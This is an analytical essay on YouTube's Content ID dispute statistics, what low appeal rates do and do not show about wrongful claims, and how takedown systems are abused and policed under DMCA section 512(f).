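When an uploader disputes a Content ID claim, the claimant decides the outcome. The claimant has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or file a formal removal request. If the claimant does nothing, the claim expires and the uploader wins. If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal. The claimant then has seven days to release the claim or file the removal request, which can bring a copyright strike. Some uploaders whose videos are blocked can skip the dispute and appeal directly.

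Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, according to YouTube's own transparency report, as summarized in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51 percent, and won 67.42 percent of those disputes. Uploaders who lost and then appealed won 75 percent of their appeals. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the claimant must go to court to keep the video down, and fewer than 1 percent of those led to a lawsuit, which is about a hundred lawsuits at most.

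For the second half of 2023, YouTube published a count for every stage:

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 | |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 | 0.41% of claims |
| Disputes the uploader won | 2,775,188 | 66.4% of disputes |
| Disputes the uploader lost | 1,405,147 | 33.6% of disputes |
| Lost disputes that the uploader appealed | 84,665 | 6.0% of lost disputes |
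| All appeals, including 94,343 that skipped the dispute stage | 179,008 | |
| Appeals the uploader won | 97,175 | 54.3% of appeals |
| Formal removals after a lost appeal | 13,486 | 16.5% of lost appeals |
| Counter-notices after those removals | 2,996 | 22.2% of those removals |

Most uploaders give up at each stage. Of those who lost a dispute, 94 percent did not appeal. Five out of six uploaders whose appeals failed canceled the appeal or deleted the video, which avoids the strike. Claimants often give up too. More than half of the appeals succeeded, although a claimant can maintain a claim on appeal only by filing a formal legal request.

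### Two readings of the same figures

YouTube treats the low dispute rate as a good sign. *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021), which introduced the first report, pointed to low levels of disputes, particularly for tools that detect matches automatically. The 2023 report adds that the process gives "real recourse" to uploaders who believe they have the right to use the material. On this reading, few people dispute claims because few claims are wrong, and the dispute process corrects the wrong ones.

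There is a reasonable case that a low rate of appeal means the decisions are right. Someone who puts a hit song under a holiday video knows who owns the song and has nothing to dispute. Filing a first dispute also takes much less effort than sending a counter-notice, so if a large share of claims were plainly wrong, more than one uploader in 200 would probably object.

Critics point out that uploaders won 60 percent of the 3.7 million disputes they filed in the first half of 2021. Keller (2021), of the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam, concluded in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* that Content ID had taken at least 2.2 million unjustified actions in those six months. He thought the real number was probably much higher, because research on takedowns suggests that only a small fraction of wronged users complain. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group,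 argued that creators have neither the time nor the money to lobby YouTube for improvements, and can't leave in protest because no other platform is comparable.

The two sides agree on the dispute rate and the success rate but disagree about how many wrong claims go undisputed, which YouTube's figures do not show.

### How much could the silence hide?

Let *r* be the share of all claims that uploaders get reversed, *s* the share of wrong claims that they dispute, and *e* the share of all claims that are wrong. Suppose for now that every dispute over a wrong claim succeeds and every dispute over a valid claim fails. Then

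*r* = *e* × *s*, so *e* = *r*/*s*.

For 2025, *r* is 0.51 percent times 67.42 percent, or about 0.35 percent of all claims. That is some 8.7 million reversed claims. The error rate depends on *s*:

| Share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute | Share of all claims that are wrong | Wrong claims in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.35% | 8.7 million |
| One in ten | 3.5% | 87 million |
| One in a hundred | 35% | 866 million |

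YouTube's figures fit every row of the table equally well. A drop in disputes next year wouldn't settle the question either, because it could mean that Content ID had improved or that more people had given up on disputing. Uploaders choose whether to dispute, and those who do presumably think they are in the right, so their 67 percent success rate can't be applied to the 2.49 billion claims that nobody disputed. The appeal figures that platforms now publish under European law have the same problem.

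The last row is hard to believe for Content ID as a whole, since it would require 99 out of 100 wronged uploaders not to dispute. It is easier to believe for particular kinds of claim. YouTube also has a public web form that anyone can use to request a removal. Uploaders sent counter-notices against 9.9 percent of the form's removals in 2025, about 20 times the dispute rate for Content ID. Part of the gap probably comes from worse claims, since YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6 percent of the form's requests to be likely false claims of ownership. Part probably comes from higher stakes, since a formal removal takes down the video and normally brings a strike. The counter-notice rate combines the two effects, so it can't be used to separate them.

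The number of appeals is also a poor measure of how many people have a good case. YouTube checks each counter-notice before passing it to the claimant, and in the second half of 2023 it forwarded only about one in five. It rejected the others mostly because they lacked a required detail or did not explain the uploader's right to use the material. YouTube gives the example of an uploader who wrote only that they had credited the copyright owner.

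### What a successful dispute proves

Even the 0.35 percent is less reliable than it looks, because YouTube counts a dispute as successful whether the claimant releases the claim or lets it expire, and it publishes one figure for both. A claimant who releases a claim may be admitting a mistake, but a claim may also expire because the claimant was too busy to respond within 30 days.

The 4,454 rights holders who actively used Content ID in 2025 received an average of nearly 2,900 disputes each, and the largest must have received far more. A record label might sensibly ignore a dispute over a video with forty views, because a lawyer's time would cost more than the advertising could earn. The claim would then expire and count as a win for the uploader even if it was valid, so Keller's 2.2 million is not a safe minimum.

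The disputes that uploaders lose can hide wrong claims, because the claimant decides whether to reject an objection to its own claim. Claimants rejected about 4.2 million disputes in 2025, and some of those claims were surely wrong. The disputes would show an error rate of 0.51 percent if every disputed claim was wrong, and almost zero if nearly all the successful disputes were against valid claims that nobody defended.

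YouTube also releases some claims that nobody has disputed. Its staff look for faulty reference files, such as a talk-show episode that includes a clip from a guest's film and triggers a claim against the filmmaker's own upload. If the claimant doesn't respond, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim based on it. The published breakdown by stage doesn't list these claims separately, so the number of reversed disputes understates how many mistakes YouTube has found.

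### Why people let wrong claims stand

Many claims are not worth disputing. Rights holders chose to monetize more than 90 percent of Content ID claims in 2025, which usually leaves the video online. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, a claim affects the video but usually not the channel. Someone who posts a school concert for the grandparents and earns no advertising money from it loses very little if a stranger collects a few cents. If an uploader cuts the claimed part instead of disputing the claim, YouTube counts the claim as unchallenged, even if the uploader had the right to use the clip.

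People who make a living from their videos have more to lose, both from a copyright claim and from disputing it. In *Copyright Gossip*, Kaye and Gray (2021) studied 144 English-language videos from 2017 to 2019 in which YouTube creators discussed copyright on the platform. Creators described weighing lost revenue against the risk that a dispute would end in a strike, since three strikes can close a channel. In twelve videos, creators recommended removing the claimed material whether or not the claim was sound. One creator replaced a song with a comic version they sang themselves.

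Kaye and Gray also found that creators in 24 of the videos called disputing pointless because the claimant decides the outcome. One compared this to a murderer ruling on his own guilt. Yet uploaders won 60 percent of disputes in the first half of 2021, soon after these videos were made. The creators couldn't have known that, because YouTube had not yet published any figures. Their own cases may also have been unusually bad, since Kaye and Gray found the videos by searching for terms such as "copyright strike." One creator, though, was surprised at how easily the right people at YouTube had fixed the problem.

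Copyright Evidence's *Fiesler and Zacher (2021) 2*, a summary of another study of online creators, reports that many did not know they could appeal a takedown. Some disliked having to give their real names. Others understood the process and were willing to use it, but expected to lose to an automated decision or a richer opponent.

Counter-notices are riskier for uploaders than Content ID disputes, and services receive very few. In interviews by Urban and colleagues for their 2016 study, only one participant reported getting more than a handful a year. Many reported none, including some large services that handled thousands of takedown notices. Services said that a typical notice frightens people who know little about copyright, and that an uploader who objects risks a lawsuit from a company with far better lawyers. Several were reluctant to encourage objections even when a notice was clearly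 invalid, because they didn't want to expose users to that risk. One rights holder agreed that the two sides were badly mismatched.

Some uploaders also have reason to hide the name and address that a counter-notice must include. One service described cases in which allegedly abusive ex-husbands had filed copyright complaints about pictures posted by their former wives to find out where the women lived. A woman in that position may not file a counter-notice even if the complaint is invalid.

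Delay also discourages people from appealing. Some large services took material down within minutes, but the law made targets wait to get it back. One service called that wait an eternity for a small business or a political campaign.

One service permanently closed accounts after three strikes, and a valid counter-notice removed one strike. Its users typically did not contest the first two notices but became much more eager to send counter-notices after the third. A third notice is no more likely to be mistaken than a first, but it threatens the whole account. Some of these users may have been trying anything to save their accounts, so the later counter-notices were not necessarily sound. But their earlier silence was not a reliable sign that they accepted the notices.

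Automattic (2017), which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, reached a similar conclusion from its own records. It reported that more than a third of the takedown notices it received lacked required information, contained errors or failed to describe the material clearly. Yet it received remarkably few counter-notices, which it attributed to users' fear of costly litigation rather than to the accuracy of the notices. Automattic has an interest in criticizing bad notices, and it did not measure users' motives, so its explanation is only an impression.

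Lawsuits are rare, according to YouTube's figures, but it isn't foolish to fear one. The people who file a counter-notice are probably the most confident, and claimants may choose not to sue them for that reason. Defending a federal case is expensive even for the winner, so even a small chance of being sued can outweigh the value of one video.

Some of the people who do object are infringers. A rights holder told Urban and colleagues that it had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two resulted from its own administrative errors. The other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites whose operators knew that it would not sue them there. A pirate beyond the reach of US courts has less to fear from sending a counter-notice than a schoolteacher in Ohio with a good fair use defense. The counter-notice rate therefore depends partly on how risky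 it is for people to object.

### What people expect they would do

Surveys can reach the people who never object. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) surveyed 1,212 people recruited through an online crowdsourcing service in March 2014. Penney asked them to imagine several situations, including one in which they received a legal notice about something they had posted. Asked whether they would challenge the notice if they believed it was wrong, 34 percent said yes, 36 percent said no and 30 percent did not know.

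Among those who said no or did not know, 81 percent cited the cost of a legal challenge. Two-thirds cited the time, 53 percent wanted to avoid trouble, and 34 percent did not know how to mount a challenge. Only 28 percent said they did not understand the legal issue. Better explanations of copyright law might therefore help some people, but most would still worry about the expense.

Answers about an imaginary notice are weak evidence of what people would do with a real one. Saying in a survey that you would challenge a notice is easier than doing it, so the 34 percent is probably too high for real notices. But the question was about a legal challenge, so the figure might be too low for a free dispute without lawyers. Penney's sample was also somewhat younger than US internet users as a whole.

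Penney also asked about speech that the notice did not target. After receiving a notice, 75 percent of respondents expected to be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online, and 72 percent less likely to share things they had made themselves. Researchers call it a chilling effect when a legal threat discourages lawful as well as unlawful activity. Women expected to hold back more than men. *Privacy and Legal Automation* (Penney, 2019) combined survey answers with an analysis of 500 Google blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had received takedown notices. Penney found that the notices probably affected women and poorer people more than others, and that information about users' rights could reduce the effect.

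A study of real accounts found a similar but much smaller effect. Matias, Mou, Penney and Klein collected public tweets from 9,818 Twitter accounts that had received takedown notices in early 2020, and compared each account's activity before and after. The accounts tweeted less often afterward, according to Lumen's interview with Penney, and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society reports the drop as 3.2 percent. The researchers had not yet looked at what people stopped posting, so some of the drop could have been infringing material, which the law is meant to discourage. Any lawful speech that was lost would be missing from the appeal figures, because people can't appeal the removal of posts they never wrote.

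### A takedown system made of mazes

Researchers can't easily test how people respond to wrong removals on a real platform, because they rarely know which removals are wrong. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, avoided this problem by replacing videos with mazes. They paired 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. One student in each pair played the platform and the other the creator, though the instructions called them only player A and player B.

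The platform player had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a path through it. A "yes" represented taking a video down, and a "no" represented leaving it up. Half the mazes had a path, so half the takedown requests were justified. The creator saw the same maze for 30 seconds, because creators usually know more about their own work.

Each player started every round with 10 tokens, and the payoffs copied the incentives of a real takedown system:

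- A takedown cost the creator 4 tokens, whether or not it was correct.
- A wrong takedown cost the platform nothing.
- Each maze that the platform wrongly left up added a 10 percent chance that it would lose everything it had earned in that set of five rounds.
- The creator could pay 2 tokens for a counter-notice, which had a 25 percent chance of reaching the platform. If it got through, it cost the platform 1 token and gave it a chance to change its answer.

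With these payoffs, a creator does best by accepting the takedown, even when certain that it is wrong. A creator who accepts keeps 6 tokens. A creator who objects has 4 left, and gets the lost 4 back only if the counter-notice gets through and the platform changes its mind. Even if the platform always changed its mind, objecting would leave the creator with an average of 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5 tokens.

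All the students played 15 rounds under these rules. In another 15 rounds, 72 students continued as before, while the other 76 could also take a complaint to an outside dispute body if the counter-notice failed. A complaint cost the creator 5 tokens. The dispute body was a computer program that always ruled correctly. If the creator won, the platform had to reverse its decision and pay the creator 8 tokens. A creator who was certain of being right could now finish the round with 11 tokens by objecting. One who objected at every stage and was wrong finished with minus 1, so guessing was risky.

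| Last 15 rounds | Counter-notice only | With outside dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong takedowns, as a share of all decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Mazes wrongly left up, as a share of all decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that creators challenged | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

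Under the counter-notice rules, both players adapted to their incentives as the game went on. Platforms made wrong decisions in 28 percent of the first 15 rounds and 42 percent of the last 15, and most of the later mistakes were wrong takedowns. Meanwhile, creators challenged 20 percent of takedowns in the early rounds but only 12 percent in the later ones. Anyone who judged the platforms by how often creators challenged takedowns would have thought they were improving.

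The number of reversals would have been even more misleading. In the last 15 rounds, these platforms made roughly 350 takedowns, about 46 percent of which were wrong, and counter-notices reversed only one. The designers built in part of this result by fixing the chance of a counter-notice getting through at 25 percent, but the students learned for themselves that objecting wasted tokens.

Once creators could go to the dispute body, they challenged takedowns nearly four times as often, although a smaller share of the decisions were wrong takedowns. They complained to it in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58 times. The platforms became less biased toward removal, but their first decisions did not become clearly more accurate, because they left up more mazes that they should have taken down. Their accuracy clearly improved only on the easy mazes, where it rose from 61 to 74 percent.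 Most of the improvement in final outcomes came from the dispute body correcting mistakes after creators complained.

The rise from 58 to 75 percent may overstate the benefit, because it compares students who had the dispute body with students who had been getting worse without it. When Fiala and Husovec compared the dispute-body group with its own first 15 rounds, correct final outcomes rose only from 70 to 75 percent, and they could not rule out chance. The much larger rise in complaints held up in both comparisons.

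Unlike the experiment, real disputes have no program that always gives the right answer. The creators who took part faced no lawsuit, gave no one their address and got their decision at once. The game had no claimants, so it could not show whether they would send better notices. Husovec had proposed this kind of dispute body in 2016, so he was testing his own idea.

Fiala and Husovec list four reasons why creators might stay silent: the material isn't worth the trouble, they assume that the platform or claimant knows the law better, they expect the platform to ignore them, or they fear retaliation. Their experiment tested only the expectation of being ignored. It showed that a credible remedy can greatly increase complaints among people who think the dispute is worth the money. It can't show how often people would complain about material they don't think is worth the trouble, such as the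 grandparents' concert video.

### Deciding a random sample again

The survey and the experiment give rough guesses for *s*, the share of wrong claims that people dispute. If uploaders disputed 34 percent of wrong claims, as Penney's respondents expected to do, the 2025 figures would imply that 1 percent of Content ID claims were wrong. In the maze game without a dispute body, creators challenged 27 percent of wrong takedowns on easy mazes and 14 percent on difficult ones. Those rates would imply that 1.3 percent and 2.5 percent of Content ID claims were wrong, respectively. None of the guesses for *s* comes from people facing a Content ID claim, so these estimates illustrate the formula but don't measure YouTube's errors.

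Measuring the errors would require checking claims that nobody disputed. An auditor could draw a random sample of a year's claims, have qualified people decide each one afresh without knowing what happened to it, and count how many were wrong. The result would not depend on uploaders' willingness to complain, because the auditor would choose the cases.

The sample doesn't need to be large. For an error rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, the usual formula for 95 percent confidence is

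*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*².

An auditor would need to check about 4,500 randomly chosen claims to estimate an error rate of 3 percent to within half a percentage point. That number hardly changes whether the platform makes 25 million claims a year or 2.5 billion. A sample of 400 would be enough for a rough answer. It should contain about one wrong claim if the true error rate is 0.35 percent, 14 if it is 3.5 percent and 140 if it is 35 percent. A few weeks' work could therefore rule out at least two of the three rows in the earlier table.

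Estimating the error rate for a particular type of claim takes a larger sample. Since claimants monetize more than 90 percent of claims, a random sample of 4,500 would include fewer than 450 that blocked or merely tracked a video. At a 3 percent error rate, the margin of error for that group would be about 1.6 points. An auditor who cared most about blocked videos should sample them separately. Disputed claims also need a separate sample, since the random sample would include only about 23 of them.

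Deciding the cases correctly is harder than choosing them. An auditor can't see a private license, just as the students who read notices for Urban and colleagues couldn't, so the auditor would need to ask both parties for evidence. An uploader who ignored the original claim may ignore the auditor too. If the uploaders with good cases are the ones who don't reply, the audit will miss errors for much the same reason that the dispute figures do. Paying people to reply might help, and the auditor should report how many cases it could not settle.

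Reviewers' mistakes matter most when errors are rare. Suppose reviewers catch every wrong claim but also fault 2 percent of the valid ones. They would then measure a true error rate of 3 percent as nearly 5 percent, and a true rate of 0.35 percent as about 2.3 percent, almost seven times too high. Two reviewers should therefore decide each case independently, and a third should settle their disagreements. Good lawyers will still disagree about some fair use cases, and the auditor should count those separately instead of classifying them as valid or wrong.

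If such an audit found that 3 percent of claims were wrong, and if every reversed claim was a mistake, then uploaders had disputed only about one wrong claim in nine. YouTube could use that ratio to interpret its dispute figures until it changed its rules, when it would have to repeat the audit. In the maze game, a new remedy nearly quadrupled the rate of challenges without clearly changing how often the platforms were wrong.

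## Who abuses takedown systems, and what stops them?

An audit of random claims would count lies and honest mistakes the same way, but they need different remedies. Better software may help someone who confuses two songs send more accurate notices, but it doesn't address deliberate lies. Court papers and platforms' own reports show people lying for four main reasons: to hurt a competitor, bury unwelcome news, extort money from the target, or collect the income from the target's work.

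### Hurting a competitor

The Dog Book sells photo books of dog breeds for $120 each. In November 2026 it sued Remus Collection, which sells similar books at the same price, in a federal court in Florida. According to the complaint, as described by Van der Sar in *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire*, Remus accused The Dog Book of copying in August, and people connected with Remus then asked their Instagram followers to report The Dog Book as a scam. Instagram suspended The Dog Book's account on September 7. After a legal warning, Remus promised through its lawyer to drop the accusation, but the reports continued and Instagram disabled the replacement accounts too.

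In early October, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, received six copyright notices against The Dog Book's posts. All six named The Dog Book as the copyright owner, but Meta acted on them and penalized the company for infringing its own copyright.

A man then contacted the company and said he was behind the strikes. He wrote that a client was paying him $1,000 to get the company's Facebook and Instagram accounts banned. He offered to withdraw the strikes if the company took its pages offline for 30 hours, long enough for him to collect his fee. One weekend The Dog Book tried this, and he complained that the pages had come back after 18 hours.

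When the company asked its contact whether Remus was the client, the contact said yes. This is weak evidence against Remus, because the contact was anonymous, was bargaining with both sides and had reason to say whatever kept the conversation going. The Dog Book puts its losses at more than $600,000. No court has tested its allegations, and the defendants have not yet appeared.

In an older and much larger case with the same motive, Google (2023) sued two men in Vietnam for abusing its accounts to send fraudulent takedown requests. According to the complaint, quoted in Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024), they had created at least 65 Google accounts and targeted more than 117,000 web addresses, or about 1,800 per account. They appeared to be linked to websites selling printed T-shirts and wanted rival sellers out of the search results. TorrentFreak's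 *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* adds that they used made-up names and impersonated celebrities, including Elon Musk. Because the men never defended the case, the judge gave Google a default judgment in September 2024, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024) records.

Google filed the lawsuit, not the T-shirt shops. Search engines don't have to tell a website when they drop a link to it, so many of the shops may never have known why they lost customers.

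Some companies make doubtful claims against rivals under their own names. *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* (2024), by the law professor Eric Goldman on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, describes how MFB Fertility told Amazon that Action Care, a rival seller of ovulation tests, had copied text such as its answers to common questions. Amazon removed the listing immediately, leaving 174 units stranded or lost. Action Care sent a counter-notice. MFB then sued and sent Amazon a copy of its complaint, and according to the law firm Perkins Coie, Amazon removed the listing again. The court later dismissed the copyright claim because any copying was limited to descriptive and legally required fragments.

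### Burying unwelcome news

Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (April 2026) reported that a false notice had briefly removed an article about a search-optimization firm, which helps websites rank higher in search results. The firm had an obvious motive, but that doesn't prove it sent the notice. Three months later, Montti (2026) warned in *Google's DMCA Crisis Is Disrupting The Web. It Will Only Get Worse* that false notices to Google were removing legitimate pages and leaving publishers stuck.

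Sometimes the sender does own the copyright. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, posts short clips of city government meetings on YouTube. The clips come from recordings by the city's public access television station, Waltham Community Access Corporation (WCAC). In September 2023, WCAC sent YouTube three notices against fifteen of the videos. YouTube removed them and temporarily disabled the channel days before a local election, according to Gedlu (2026), in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*. YouTube restored the videos two months later, after a long intervention by EFF, which represents Channel 781.

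Channel 781 says the station wanted to censor it. The station's staff thought that clips taken straight from its recordings, with no commentary, were not fair use. Both could be true, since an owner may sincerely believe a claim is valid and also welcome its effect.

### Extortion

CCStartup's *Scammers are weaponizing Meta's copyright tool to extort Facebook and Instagram influencers* (2024) describes an influencer from Iraq whose posts a scammer had taken down. The scammer wanted $3,000 to restore them. For $1,000 a month, or $7,000 a year paid in advance, the scammer would also stop sending false requests. This is one person's account, but the monthly and annual prices suggest that the scammer expected repeat business.

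Earlier copyright scams usually arrived as emails pretending to be from Facebook, which the target could ignore. A real takedown is harder to ignore because it removes the target's posts, and the scammer can charge to withdraw the notice. A target who pays might get the posts back the same day, while one who sends a counter-notice under US law must wait at least 10 business days and give the scammer their name and address.

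### Collecting money on other people's work

Someone who falsely claims copyright in a video can also leave it online and take the income. In late 2021, the US Department of Justice indicted two men for collecting millions of dollars in YouTube advertising revenue by posing as representatives of rights holders (TorrentFreak, *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*).

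Similar allegations now concern Rights Manager, Meta's counterpart to Content ID. The tool finds copies of a registered video on Facebook and Instagram and lets the registered owner monitor, block or otherwise act on them. In July 2026 Thyagarajan, in *Facebook's edit function misused to backdate posts and claim copyright*, reported on lawsuits that two Indian creators, Pushkar Raj Thakur and Neeraj Joshi, brought in the Delhi High Court. They say strangers copied their videos, made the copies look older than the originals, and used them to send copyright strikes. The impostors can also earn money from the videos, according to RightsTech's *Copyright Scammers Weaponized Meta’s Rights Manager with Backdating Exploit* (2026).

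Meta told the court that it would investigate and would preserve Joshi's account unless it had already disabled the account permanently. The judge ordered Meta to give Joshi the subscriber details and internet address logs that could identify the impostors. Meta's system upholds an impostor's ownership claim by default, but Joshi, the real owner, needed a court order to learn who had made the claim.

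### Why a false claim does so much damage

The four kinds of abuse exploit the same features of the system. Let *a* be the chance that the service grants a claim, *G* what the result is worth to the sender, *c* the cost of sending it, *q* the chance that the sender ever has to pay for lying, and *D* the amount. Lying pays when

*aG* > *c* + *qD*.

Removing material is usually cheaper for the service than refusing, so *a* is large. Web forms make *c* almost zero. Delay increases *G* because the service acts before it hears from the target and must wait before restoring anything. The expected penalty, *qD*, is therefore nearly all that deters abuse.

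False takedown notices do much more harm when they lead to strikes, because three strikes can close a YouTube channel. Suppose a channel has 200 equally popular videos and earns $5,000 a month. Losing one video for two weeks costs it about $12, and losing three costs $35. If those three removals bring three strikes and the channel closes for the same two weeks, it loses about $2,300, or 67 times as much. A dishonest sender therefore gets far more from the third notice than from the first. The contractor in the Dog Book case seems to have understood this, since one of the messages he forwarded said that the payment was for a "definitive ban," not for removing any particular picture.

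Section 512 has a rule against repeat infringers but no matching rule against people who repeatedly send false notices. Services can make their own rules, and YouTube warns in Google's *Submit a copyright removal request* that it may close the account of anyone who misuses the process. Losing an account should worry a creator with a successful channel, but not someone who can open 65 accounts.

YouTube also lets a claimant give the uploader seven days to act before the video is removed, so the uploader can avoid a strike. An honest claimant who mainly wants the video gone loses little by choosing this delay. A claimant who wants the strike won't choose it, so the delay does little against abuse as long as it is optional. Making it standard for claimants without a record would make strikes harder to abuse, but it would also let pirates keep a new film up for another week.

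### Can the target sue?

Congress anticipated false notices. Under Section 512(f), anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing, or who lies in a counter-notice, is liable for the resulting damages, including legal fees. The person suing must prove that the statement was false in a way that mattered, that the sender knew it was false, that the service relied on it, and that a loss resulted.

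Proving that the sender knew a takedown notice was false is usually the hardest part of suing over it. In *Lenz v. Universal*, the "dancing baby" case, a woman sued Universal Music after it had YouTube remove a home video of her child dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that a sender must consider fair use before sending a notice. It also followed an older ruling, *Rossi*, which requires only that the sender sincerely believe the material infringes, even if that belief is unreasonable. The case ended in a confidential settlement.

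Channel 781's lawsuit against WCAC showed how little a sender has to consider fair use before requesting a takedown. On August 18, 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled for the station without a trial. One of its employees had read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use. The employee thought that some of Channel 781's videos might qualify, and the station targeted only clips with no editing or commentary beyond a title and captions. The judge accepted that this analysis may have been poor but found that the station had sincerely made it. Even if Channel 781 could prove that the station wanted to censor it, the result would be the same. In Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, Goldman recalls predicting this outcome after *Lenz*, when he imagined a sender testifying that they thought about fair use and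 decided it probably didn't apply.

The sincere-belief test is defensible because fair use is hard to predict, and a photographer who had to pay damages whenever a judge later disagreed might not dare to send a notice. But an objective test could avoid this problem by punishing only beliefs that no reasonable person would hold. EFF, which plans to appeal, has long wanted such a test. EFF's *What Proponents of Digital Replica Laws Can Learn* (2025) criticized the NO FAKES bill, a proposal in Congress on AI-generated imitations of people, because it would also let senders escape liability if their belief was sincere.

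Courts differ in how strictly they apply the test. In the ovulation-test case, the judge thought willful blindness, meaning a deliberate failure to look, could count as knowledge, and let Action Care's claim proceed. The court in *Moonbug* treated carelessness as enough, but the Massachusetts judge declined to follow it.

People do occasionally win under section 512(f):

| Case | Who won | How |
|---|---|---|
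| *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* (2004) | The side of college students who had published a voting-machine company's leaked emails | Contested ruling, then $125,000 |
| *Automattic v. Steiner* (2015) | The owner of WordPress.com and a student journalist who had written about a group called Straight Pride UK | The sender did not defend the case |
| *Alper Automotive v. Day to Day Imports* | Alper, the target of the notices | Three-day trial, upheld on appeal |
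| *Bungie v. Minor* (2024) | A game company that a player had impersonated in 96 notices | The player admitted it |
| *Global Brothers v. Golby* (2025) | A copyright owner, over a false counter-notice | Ruling on the seller's own written answers |

In Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!*, Goldman could name only *Diebold* as an earlier contested win. According to the legal news site JD Supra, no court had awarded damages under section 512(f) before *Steiner*. Both can be true if Diebold agreed to pay after the court found it liable. In *Bungie*, the player was angry that the company had taken down one of his own videos, which had been online for eight years. He sent takedown notices against other fans' videos, and the judge accepted that these notices had hurt the company's reputation.

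People who sue over false notices or counter-notices may recover little even if they win. The law firm Finnegan reports that the court in *Steiner* awarded legal costs and the value of time spent on the notice, but nothing for damage to reputation, emotional distress or the journalist's chilled speech. In a group of cases over false counter-notices, Viral DRM sought $2,500 to $12,500 for each claim. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Viral DRM Awarded Damages for Its 512(f) Claims, But At What Cost?* explains that the court found Viral DRM had not proved the harm, partly because there was no evidence that YouTube had restored the videos.

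Legal fees can be much larger than these sums. In a DMCA dispute over music, a jury found one side liable, but the judge refused to award the winning company any of the $629,518 it claimed in fees. The Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal in 2025.

Section 512(f) may not stop the notices either. In September 2026 a federal court in Texas refused to order a halt to them because the section provides only for damages. Other courts have occasionally issued such orders. Many courts hold that section 512(f) replaces state-law claims over false notices, such as claims of interference with business. The same month, an Oregon judge dismissed such a claim but let an artist's section 512(f) claim over suspended online shops proceed. Goldman argues that this leaves victims worse off than if the section did not exist.

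By this formula, a possible award of $125,000 deters a contractor paid $1,000 from lying only if the chance of having to pay it is above roughly 0.8 percent. The actual chance is probably lower, since only a few wins are on record, compared with billions of requests. For someone abroad who ignores the court, it is practically zero.

The rule misses most abusers because a sender with a known name and address can usually claim to have believed the notice, and a sender who plainly lied has often hidden their identity. Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns* suggests that the Copyright Claims Board, a US tribunal for small copyright disputes, is a more realistic place for many of these cases, but only when the sender is in the United States.

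### Limiting who can complain

A service can also discourage lying by vetting people before giving them more powerful tools. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* describes three tiers on YouTube. Anyone can use the public web form. At the end of 2023, more than 3 million channels had access to the Copyright Match Tool, which finds copies of their videos elsewhere on YouTube, and about 7,700 partners, such as film studios and record labels, had access to Content ID.

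In 2025, just over 6 percent of requests made through YouTube's web form were likely false ownership claims, more than ten times the rate for its other removal tools, according to the company's report, quoted by macaw.me. The figures for late 2023 were almost the same, and the web form's rate was 8.6 percent in the first half of 2021. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, typical cases include a person pretending to be a celebrity and a creator trying to remove a video that competes for the same audience.

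Vetting probably explains much of the gap, but the figures don't show how much. YouTube's reviewers count only false claims of ownership, so they would not count WCAC's notices, because the station did own its recordings. The comparison also covers requests to remove videos, while most Content ID claims take the advertising money and leave the video up. Even if only one in 10,000 of Content ID's 2.5 billion claims in 2025 came from a false owner, that would be 250,000 claims.

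A lie also does more damage in the restricted system. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, YouTube says it keeps the number of users small partly because a single bad reference file can affect hundreds or even thousands of videos. Suppose one in 1,000 users of an open form lies and hits one video, while one in 10,000 vetted users lies and hits 1,000 videos. Per user, the vetted system then has a tenth as many liars but does 100 times as much damage. Bechtold and colleagues found copyright trolls among Content ID users, so vetting does not keep all of them out.

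Restrictions on access to takedown tools hurt small claimants. Mohit Kumar, an Indian business coach who posts educational videos, told the Delhi High Court in August 2026 that scammers had registered his videos in Meta's Rights Manager and used them to send strikes against him. His lawyer said that Meta had refused him access to the tool three times, while accounts with a few hundred followers seemed to have it. Kanchwala, in *Delhi High Court Questions Meta Over Copyright Protection Tool Access*, quotes the judge comparing this to "giving the key to the robber and not to the owner of the house."

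Meta told the court that it had reversed the strikes and restored the videos, and that it had never suspended Kumar's accounts. It agreed to review his application again and to show the court its criteria for access. The judge attributed a growing number of similar cases to loopholes.

Giving everyone access would help impostors as well as owners like Kumar. Checking applicants' identities doesn't solve the problem, because a real person can register someone else's video. Scammers can also buy their way past the check, and CCStartup reports that some were getting into Rights Manager through black markets. The service would have to check who owns each work, at least when a new reference file matches videos from an established account. That is slower and more expensive, which is presumably why services vet people instead.

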